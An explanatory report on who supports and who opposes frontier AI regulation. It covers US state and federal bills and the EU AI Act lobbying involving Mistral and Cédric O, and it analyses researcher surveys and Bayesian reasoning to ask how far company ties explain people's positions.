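# Who supports and who opposes frontier AI regulation, and how far company ties explain it

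## Positions, affiliations and what one can tell about the other

Frontier AI regulation means binding rules for companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them, the cost of training or the developer's revenue. Proposals since 2023 range from requiring companies to publish a safety plan to requiring them to get a licence before releasing a model.

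AI researchers and executives disagree in public about whether governments should regulate frontier AI, and many of them work for, own shares in or receive money from an organisation that the rules would affect. Supporters of a law have accused its opponents of speaking for the companies that would have to pay for it, while opponents have accused its supporters of speaking for donors who want it or large firms that would gain from it. Some of these accusations may well be right. But a person's position can suit their employer for several reasons, so the match by itself is weak evidence that they are speaking for the employer.

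The effects of frontier AI laws are not yet known well enough to settle the dispute over them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, covers the new laws in the European Union, South Korea and California and concludes that it is too early to assess in detail how they will affect companies' risk management or actual harm. Outsiders trying to judge whether a rule is worth having therefore depend a good deal on what people close to the technology say about it.

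### What the rules would require

Most state frontier AI laws in the US are transparency laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 with nearly the same text and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. New York's fines for repeat violations go up to $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

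*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks up to June 2026: six state bills, the EU's code of practice, one set of voluntary company commitments and one company's proposal. It found that all nine have the developer write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess a model's dangerous capabilities and take measures against them. There is less agreement on other duties. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 and RAISE but removed it before the governors signed, while Illinois kept it in its SB 315. California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, required developers to be able to shut a model down. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not. CSIS notes that the bills that became law were the modest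 ones that mirror what the industry was already doing.

Proposals in Congress have since gone a good deal further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what a developer must do first:

- The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers.
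- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, hold models to government standards before internal or external use, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain in capability.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is licensing.

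Licensing proposals differ in what they would license. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), an early and detailed case for such rules, separates a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A developer would get the deployment licence by showing that it meets a set of safety standards, much as a drug maker does. The argument for also licensing development is that a model can be stolen or leaked before its release. A development licence could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. A more far-reaching proposal would license companies themselves. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate and would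 have to renew it every ten years.

### Why "for" and "against" mislead

With a range this wide, hardly anybody is for or against regulation as such. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, wants federal guardrails on AI, yet it objected to the FRONTIER Act when the bill was introduced in July 2026. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* argues that the bill would override state laws immediately (preemption), while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to establish. ARI also objected to letting developers decide for themselves whether to release a risky model. The bill's supporters saw the override as a merit. The announcement from the office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the bill's two sponsors, quotes a colleague who praises uniform standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork.

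The bill changed in November, when the other sponsor, Lori Trahan, circulated an outline that would keep state laws where they protect more than the federal rule, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Someone could therefore have opposed the July version and welcomed the November one, or the reverse, without changing their views.

Company proposals are just as hard to sort. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises the draft. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, submit to outside evaluators and report major incidents. It would also override some state laws. The government could block a model only through a federal judge, and only if there were a foreseeable,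 near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. This is a lot of regulation compared with having no federal law, but much less than in the MONITOR Act, and it could weaken the protection residents already have in states with stricter laws.

Opponents of regulation also differ in what they want. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues against AI-specific statutes, but he would still hold AI companies to the general law of liability, contract and crime, which he thinks courts can use to handle the harms. A usable record of someone's position has to include which bill they meant, which version of it, and what they would have preferred instead.

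### The kinds of affiliation

An affiliation is any tie that could give a person a stake in the rules. A conflict of interest exists where such a tie could bias a judgement that other people rely on, whether or not it does. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest therefore describes her situation without accusing her of bias.

Salary is the most obvious tie, and it ends with the job. But a researcher who left a company three years ago may still have most of her wealth in its shares, and so may stand to lose more from a costly rule than a junior employee who joined last month. Some advisory posts pay well, and even unpaid ones bring access and standing. Research grants, in money or computing time, influence a university group most when it needs them renewed. Donations mostly tie organisations, such as a think tank that could not pay its staff without one particular donor, and they tie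 the staff indirectly. This holds whether the donor is a chip company, an investor or a charitable foundation with no product to sell, because the grantee wants the next grant.

A job that someone hopes to get is the hardest tie to see. A doctoral student who expects to apply to a frontier developer, or a government official who expects to leave for one, has nothing to put on a disclosure form. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues list the "revolving door" and donations among the ways an industry can shape officials' incentives.

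### Four explanations of a match

Suppose that most employees of companies that oppose a bill also oppose it themselves. At least four things could cause this pattern, and more than one may apply to the same person.

In a selection effect, the stance comes before the tie. People who think AI regulation is premature take jobs at companies that agree, and foundations worried about AI fund researchers who were already worried. In an incentive effect, the tie changes what a person believes or says, through money, career or loyalty. This does not require dishonesty, since people can sincerely come to believe what suits them. Inside knowledge is something a person learned by working at the company, such as how well its safety tests work, that would justify the stance for anyone who knew it. A speech constraint is a contract, threat or custom that keeps people from stating their actual view, so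 the public hears only the employer's position.

These differ in what one should expect to see when circumstances change.

| If this is at work | When a person changes job | When staff speak anonymously | When the company's commercial position changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | The stance stays as it was before the move | Same answer as in public | Individuals keep their views; some leave, and new recruits differ |
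| Incentive effect | The stance drifts towards the new employer's interest | Same answer if the tie has changed beliefs, another answer if it has changed only speech | The stance follows the interest, without new evidence about risk |
| Inside knowledge | The stance survives departure; newcomers shift once they learn what insiders know | Same answer as in public | No change, unless new facts arrive too |
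| Speech constraint | The public stance changes on leaving, or when the contract lapses | A different answer from the public one | The public line moves with the company; private views don't |

Real cases rarely fit neatly into one category. An engineer who resigns and then calls for strict rules may be saying what she couldn't say before, she may be adapting to her new employer, or she may have changed her mind first and left because of it. An earlier dated statement, such as an email or an old blog post, can help to tell these apart, as can evidence that she has sold her shares. The people who reply to anonymous surveys may not be typical of the staff.

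The best test for an incentive effect is probably whether individuals' views shift when their company's commercial position changes, since selection and inside knowledge would both predict stable views. But a company's commercial position tends to change when it has a new model, which also provides new information about risk, so views could shift for either reason.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that scientists reviewing each other's grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their expertise improved decisions at least as much as their bias harmed them, so using only impartial reviewers could have made the decisions worse. *When the Experts Are Biased*, Kellogg Insight's plain account of the work, draws a parallel with the regulation of Wall Street. The size of the effect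 may not carry over to AI companies, since an engineer's shares in her employer are a stronger source of bias than a reviewer's fondness for his own field. But disregarding everyone with a company tie would clearly lose some expertise.

### Weighing what people say

Probability theory gives a way to discount a statement without throwing it out. The rule is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

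The prior odds are how likely one thought a claim was before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are how likely one should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability if it were false. If the ratio is 1, the statement should not change the odds.

In an invented example, a listener starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that a certain bill is worth its costs. An expert without ties would support the bill with probability 0.7 if it is worth its costs and 0.2 if it is not. If the expert supports the bill, the listener's odds are multiplied by 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5. They become 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 3.5 ÷ 4.5, or 78%. The table applies the same steps, also with invented numbers, to employees of two companies, one that favours the bill and one that opposes it.

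| Speaker | Supports if true | Supports if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after support | Probability after no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert without ties | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% | 27% |
| Employee of a firm that favours the bill | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% | 25% |
| Employee of a firm that opposes the bill | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 91% | 45% |

Support from the favouring firm's employee raises the listener's estimate only from 50% to 56%, because she would probably have supported the bill anyway. If she declines to support it, the estimate should drop to 25%, a bigger change than the untied expert's refusal would justify. Silence or opposition from the opposing firm's employees is expected, so it lowers the estimate only to 45%, while support from one of them is the strongest evidence in the table. This is why people give weight to statements against interest, meaning public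 positions that would leave the speaker or the speaker's employer worse off if they prevailed.

The 91% is also the least reliable figure in the table, because it depends on the 0.02, the chance that such an employee would back a bad bill, which is hard to measure. If the true figure is 0.1, perhaps because the employee has fallen out with her managers or is about to join a rival, the ratio is 2 and the probability only 67%. The support must also really go against the person's own interests. An executive who calls for regulation in general, without backing a specific bill, gives up very little. In December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described it as unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

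Inside knowledge also affects the calculation. Suppose the employee whose firm is in favour knows enough to recognise a bad bill, and would support one with probability 0.45 instead of 0.7. Her likelihood ratio rises to 2 and the posterior probability that the bill is good rises to 67%, though her salary is the same. The effect of a company tie on testimony depends on how much it widens or narrows the gap between the probabilities of supporting a good bill and a bad one, and one can't tell that from a job title.

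### Ten signatures from one firm

You can multiply the ratios of several people who sign an open letter only if, given whether the claim is true, each signature is independent of the others. If ten employees of the favouring firm signed independently in this sense, ten factors of 0.9 ÷ 0.7 would come to about 12 and take the listener from 50% to 93%. But colleagues share an employer and an interest in its share price, talk to each other, and have often read the same internal memo, so their signatures are probably not independent. In the extreme case, where the other nine sign whatever the first one signs, the nine add nothing and the listener stays at 56%.

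Most letters will fall somewhere between these two cases. If each of the other nine colleagues, once the first has signed, signs with probability 0.95 when the bill is good and 0.9 when it is bad, the ten signatures together have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, and the listener ends up 68% confident that the bill is good. Ten colleagues' signatures are therefore stronger evidence than one, but far less than ten times as strong.

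Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning goes. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warns that a layperson should not simply go by the number of experts on each side, relying on the principle that opinions which depend on one another add no weight. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that the principle holds in general. The invented numbers show how both can be partly right. A follower's signature adds no evidence if they would sign anything, but it adds a little if they would have refused to sign a bad letter.

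### Testimony and argument

All of this concerns testimony, which is a statement that one has reason to believe because of who makes it. "I have worked on these systems for ten years and this bill would help" is testimony, and a listener may discount it because of the speaker's ties. An argument gives reasons that the listener can check, and their quality does not depend on who gives them. For example, ARI complained that the FRONTIER Act would have switched off state laws years before the auditors were ready. One can check this by reading the bill and asking how long it takes to build an auditing profession, regardless of who pays ARI. An argument from a company's lobbyist should be judged the same way.

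An argument may rest on a fact that only insiders know, such as what compliance would cost a particular firm. That premise is testimony, even if the rest is argument. People also choose which arguments to present. A lobbyist can make sound points against a bill and leave out sound points in its favour. The points made still deserve an answer on their merits, but a listener who knows about the lobbyist's ties has good reason to look for the ones left out.

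### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Ties matter for institutions as well as for the judgement of individuals. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Wei and colleagues' definition requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. It therefore excludes bad laws that no company asked for and good laws that companies helped to write.

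The best-known account of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires regulation and has it run for its own benefit. Critics usually make a similar charge against AI companies that ask for regulation, saying they want rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Dickinson argues against AI-specific statutes partly on the ground that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

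But capture can also produce rules that are too weak, or none. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, and most of the experts worried more about weak or absent rules than about excessive ones. Most also did not think American AI policy was captured at that point. The sample was small and included nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence of how common either kind of capture is. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Capture means a departure from the public interest, so people who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about what counts as capture.

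*Bootleggers and Baptists*, by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the classic account of how private interest and sincere belief can lead people to support the same rule. Yandle wrote it in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, after he was surprised to find that industries did not always oppose costly regulation and sometimes feared losing it. His example is a law closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it closes their competitors for a day. The politician gets a moral cause from the Baptists and resources from the bootleggers.

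In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle adds that the details of a rule usually matter more to the bootleggers than its principle. They would support a ban on Sunday sales, but never one on Sunday drinking. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty coal, because their cleaner competitors had lost their advantage. He lists signs to look for, such as stricter standards for new entrants than for existing firms, exemptions for incumbents, and rules that prescribe a technology rather than a result.

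Those signs are mixed for frontier regulation. Many of the bills apply only to developers above a high threshold of computing, cost or revenue, so they burden large firms and spare small ones, the opposite of the scrubber rule. Yet a law that requires what the leading companies already do costs them little, and it can cost a large latecomer more. A company might also want a federal override of stricter state laws for its own reasons, whatever it thinks about safety.

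A coalition of bootleggers and Baptists can form against a rule just as easily, between companies that would save money without it and people who believe on principle that the state should leave new technology alone. In either case, the bootleggers' profits don't prove the Baptists wrong. Yandle could assign the two motives to two groups of people, but an AI researcher who owns shares in her employer and believes in its policy has both, and may not know which one explains her position.

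## What surveys show about researchers in universities and in companies

A few surveys of AI researchers record where respondents work, which makes it possible to compare researchers in universities and companies. University researchers trust AI companies a good deal less than company researchers do. It is harder to say whether they also want more regulation, because the surveys that compare the two groups give no separate figures on that question.

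### Trust in companies and in government

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. They listed people who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and emailed them between August and October 2024. About 12% answered, of whom 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Too few worked for nonprofits or government for Pew to report their answers separately.

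Of the experts at universities, 60% had "not too much" or no confidence in US companies to "develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", compared with 39% of those at companies. The table shows this result alongside other questions that the report splits by employer.

| Answer | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
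| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
| Would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% | 50% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 55% | 63% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 75% | 80% |

With roughly 670 university experts and 210 company experts, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 8 points between the groups. The 21-point gap in trust in companies is much larger than that. The 8-point gap in trust in government is right at that limit, and McClain and colleagues describe the two groups' views of government as similar.

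Company experts gave more positive answers than university experts in every row, including the one about government. If they were repeating an anti-regulation line from their employers, they might have expressed less confidence in government than university experts did. Company experts may trust companies more partly because they are more optimistic about AI in general. But the gap in trust in companies is nearly twice as large as any other gap in the table, so general optimism probably doesn't explain all of it.

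The survey also asked whether respondents were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not far enough. Among all experts, 56% were more concerned about too little regulation, 28% were more concerned about too much, and 16% were unsure. Appendix B of the report breaks down many of the answers by employer but has no table for this question.

Company staff make up only a fifth of the sample, so the overall figure is very weak evidence of their views. It would still be 56% if only a third of them feared too little regulation, as long as about 63% of researchers at universities did. The question is also a poor guide to opinion on frontier regulation, because "the use of AI" covers hiring software and facial recognition, for example, as well as the development of frontier models.

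Distrust of companies does not determine what someone thinks about a law either. McClain and colleagues interviewed 30 of the experts at greater length. One who worked at a university called regulation very important, but had watched congressional hearings and doubted that legislators understood AI well enough to write it. Another, who worked at a company, did not think responsibility had much influence on what companies pursue or how quickly they release it. Neither answer fits the idea that people repeat what suits their employer, though two interviews can't show how common such views are.

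### A rule that would cost companies money

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), comes closest to comparing university and company researchers' views on a specific rule. In June and July 2024, the team emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

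O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers which texts and images AI companies should be allowed to use to train their models. Among academic researchers, 47% chose the strictest answer, that companies should need explicit permission from the original creator, compared with 43% of industry researchers. The difference was not significant. Such a rule would be expensive for any company that trains large models on material from the web, so if employees' views closely followed their employers' costs, the gap would probably be bigger. But many of the industry respondents probably work for firms that don't train such models, which weakens this evidence.

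Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, a view that might suit their employers. But they were also more likely to name jobs or hype as their biggest worry about AI, and companies that sell AI have little reason to welcome either concern. Among company researchers, 9% named jobs and 7% named hype, compared with 7% and 4% of university researchers.

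On other questions about rules, O'Donovan and colleagues give figures only for the whole sample. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts, though "responsible" could mean anything from a moral duty to legal liability. About 4% named regulation as their main worry, but that category combines fears of too much regulation with fears of too little, so it can't be counted as support or opposition.

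### Safety researchers stand further apart

University and company staff look fairly similar compared with people who work on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, including 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied.

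The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI averaged 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" averaged 2.71 in industry, 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers. Industry staff disagreed more strongly than academics with the claim that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29).

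Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Among industry researchers, 36% wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. Three quarters of the safety researchers answered "eventually, but not soon". None of the nine statements mentions regulation, and someone who wants slower development may still not trust the government to bring it about.

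The groups are also very small. The industry percentages on timing can't come from 18 people but do fit 14 answers, which would make the 36% five people. The safety researchers' averages on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of the ten rated them. A gap of 0.3 between academics and industry is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference, though a gap of 1.7 between academics and safety researchers is harder to explain by chance.

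Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which Field gives as his own affiliation. They too have an institutional tie, and both selection into the fellowship and hopes of a career in AI safety could have shaped their answers.

### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

These cross-sectional surveys record people's views at one point in time. They can measure how far apart two groups are, but can't show whether the difference comes from selection, incentive, inside knowledge or constraints on speech.

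Pew's figures on trust in companies could have arisen in at least two quite different ways. Across the university and company groups together, about 55% have little or no confidence in companies. If nobody ever changed their mind, and about 17% of these sceptics took company jobs compared with 33% of everyone else, selection alone would produce the 60% in the university group and the 39% in the company group.

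The same figures, 60% and 39%, could also arise if job choice had nothing to do with trust. In that case, 60% of the people who join companies would start out as sceptics, the same as at universities, and working at a company would change the minds of about a third of those sceptics. It would still be unclear whether they changed their minds because of the salary or because they saw how carefully their colleagues work. A survey would have to question the same people before and after they change jobs to show whether their views changed at the company or already differed when they joined.

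The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to who pays them. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. This 27-point gap is more than three times the gap between company and university staff on the same question. If the company group has a higher proportion of men, gender accounts for some of the difference by employer. The published tables break down the results by gender and by employer, but not by both together. Students, who made up 40% of the experts, also complicate the comparison, because some of the people counted under universities probably hope for a company job.

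Field found that the experts least worried about AI were the least familiar with ideas from safety research, and he suggests that better explanations of those ideas would help. He may be right, but the lack of worry could have come first, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety.

### Who did not answer

Between 88% and 92% of the people invited to these surveys did not take part. This is a problem if people's willingness to answer is related to their opinions, especially if the relationship is stronger at companies than at universities. For example, sceptical company staff might not answer because they worry that their employer would object.

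Only a strong effect of this kind could create the whole gap in trust. If company experts were as sceptical as university experts, at 60%, the sceptics among them would have to answer less than half as often as their colleagues to bring the figure down to 39%. Nonresponse could more easily account for the small differences in the table. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues from October 2023, found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but groups with the same response rate can still differ in which of their members reply.

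A bigger difficulty is that "industry" covers many kinds of companies. Pew's company experts could include anyone from an engineer at a frontier developer to an analyst at a bank, and its 21 conferences included one on AI in finance and one on language technology in healthcare. Most frontier bills would not apply to a bank or a hospital software firm, and some of these firms might want stricter rules for the developers whose models they buy. An average over all of them is weak evidence about the views of staff at the few companies that the bills target.

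Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The group invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and it published the results in September 2026. About 10% responded, and the group analysed 1,580 replies. It thinks staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at such venues. Portfolio gives the results for all respondents together, so they don't add to the comparison by employer.

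Surveys on frontier regulation could improve by seeking out employees of frontier developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, deliberately sought participants from universities, government, industry and civil society. Of the invitations that could be tracked, 20% led to a completed survey. For now, letters that employees sign are the other main measure of what they think, though signatories are even more self-selected than survey respondents.

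### Old answers to a fast-moving question

The comparisons by employer are also old. The Pew and UCL researchers collected their answers in 2024, and Field published his paper in January 2025. AI Impacts published its results in 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. All the answers were collected before California and New York passed their frontier AI laws.

Researchers' views can change a lot within a few years. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% at the end of 2024. The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the latest one. An older survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, which Baobao Zhang and colleagues published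 in 2021, predates these changes. Field cites a median forecast of 2060 for human-level AI from Zhang's team.

*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report from Playtech, describes a more recent survey, which the online publication Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026. It questioned 103 people who had written AI papers, and nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. This may be the same survey, with the answers for slowing and stopping added together. In any case, a sample of 103 would be too small for a useful comparison of employers. If a fifth of them worked at companies, as in the Pew survey, that would be about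 20 people.

### The voices in public debate

News reports in September 2026 mostly gave the views of a few prominent people. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Field notes that estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, given by Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher.

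Surveyed researchers are spread out between these positions. In the AI Impacts survey, 49% gave less than a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power, about 25% gave at least 10% but less than 25%, and 26% gave 25% or more. But in the UCL survey, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), a member of the UCL team contrasts their results with headlines about AI "doomers".

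The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which she may regard as certain. The UCL question measures priorities, so its low figure for existential risk does not mean that the other 97% dismiss it. Asking for a probability has a different weakness, because respondents may give a number even if they have hardly thought about the subject.

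The people who run these surveys have positions of their own. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and that its questions treat researchers as forecasters. They argue that policymakers should spend less effort on speculative future risks, and the answers to their open-ended question suit this view. A reader has reason to want both sets of figures, even if neither team did anything wrong.

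O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that a few powerful voices dominate the debate and that journalists should look for more diverse ones. Some of the best-known people in the debate lead AI companies, as the UCL team pointed out in remarks quoted by Tech Brew (2025), so the public hears a lot from people with very large stakes. But a typical survey respondent may work on image recognition and know little about how a frontier developer tests its models, so the average opinion of several thousand respondents can't settle how much weight Christiano's warning deserves.

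## The EU AI Act: Mistral, a former minister and the rules for general-purpose models

The European Union passed binding rules for frontier developers before any American state did, and the dispute over them is documented in letters, meeting records and sworn testimony. One participant, a former French digital minister, became a shareholder in Mistral, a Paris developer that the rules would cover. His case comes close to a direct comparison of one person's stance before and after a change of job.

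### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) recounts. The strictest duties were for "high-risk" uses, for example in education and employment. General-purpose models were hard to classify by use, because one model can draft a job advert or an exam and its developer doesn't know what each customer will use it for. Some drafts therefore treated the models themselves as high-risk.

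In a seven-page paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. TIME published the paper with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

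The version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 contained neither that amendment nor the wording that made general-purpose systems inherently high-risk. It instead created a separate category for "foundation models", whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category and had written the 2022 paper at policymakers' request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was meanwhile calling for licensing in the United States.

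Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, read OpenAI's paper for TIME and said of the company, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had asked for much the same thing, so the outcome alone can't show how much OpenAI's paper mattered.

### The letter of June 2023

Fortune (2023) reported that two weeks after Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives signed an open letter opposing Parliament's version of the Act. The letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, is more moderate than its reputation. Its signatories wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert regulator, working "in dialogue with the economy". They objected to regulating foundation models heavily regardless of how they are used. But they also wrote that safety testing before the release of new models must be enforced, a requirement that applies to the models themselves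 rather than to their uses.

The company researchers who signed the letter were all senior. They include Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, Mistral's three founders, and the heads of AI or science at the defence company Helsing and at Renault. Only two signatories list a university post and nothing else. Nobody signed for Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. The letter therefore doesn't show what ordinary research staff thought.

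Most of the other signatories come from companies that buy AI, such as Carrefour, Heineken and Siemens. Their interest is less obvious than Mistral's, because if the developer of a model has few duties, more of the work of making it safe and lawful can fall on the companies that use it. Microsoft and Google had argued for that division of duties. These executives may have feared higher prices or losing access to models, or they may have signed because people they knew asked them to.

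The letter's list of affiliations is also incomplete. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve signed as head of the health insurer Alan, but Fortune (2025) describes him as a co-founding adviser and board member of Mistral. Cédric O signed only as a former secretary of state, though he had become a shareholder in Mistral two months earlier. The letter lists three signatories as being from Mistral, but at least five had ties to it.

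### Three governments ask for codes of conduct

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that asked for less regulation than the executives had accepted. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report quoted by TechInformed. They wanted no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe reported that developers would publish data sheets with a model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications of AI because the risks lie there.

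German companies had made the same argument. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites papers in which the German developer Aleph Alpha urged the government to regulate applications but not models. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In France, President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and the state had announced it the next.

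The governments got part of what they wanted. The December 2023 deal kept binding transparency duties for general-purpose models and added heavier duties for models above a threshold of training compute. Only GPT-4 exceeded that threshold at the time, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The deal dropped most of the other duties Parliament had proposed. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable", and the head of Aleph Alpha thought it was fine. Huang, reporting for The Information when Parliament approved the final law, also attributed the looser rules to pressure from the three countries on behalf of these companies.

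Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. This embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to American companies. Some members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The evidence was thin, consisting of the timing and the impression of people in the negotiations that the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end. Mistral had a strong reason of its own to want lighter rules, whether or not it was talking to Microsoft.

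### Cédric O before and after Mistral

O was secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting company, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a hearing where he testified under oath.

| Date | O's position | What he wanted |
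|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Secretary of state | More regulation, even if Europe's framework had to differ from America's |
| May 2023 | Mistral shareholder and adviser | Agreement between Europe and the US on how to oversee AI |
| June 2023 | Mistral shareholder and adviser | Revision of Parliament's version, with lighter rules for foundation models |
| May 2026 | Founder of an AI education company | Strict rules for high-risk uses, none based on a model's training compute |

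Corporate Europe Observatory, which found the 2022 statement, presents the contrast with 2023 as a reversal. It also names O as one of the open letter's three initiators. By the summer he was running Mistral's EU relations from a new lobbying office in Brussels, according to Social Europe. He also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI.

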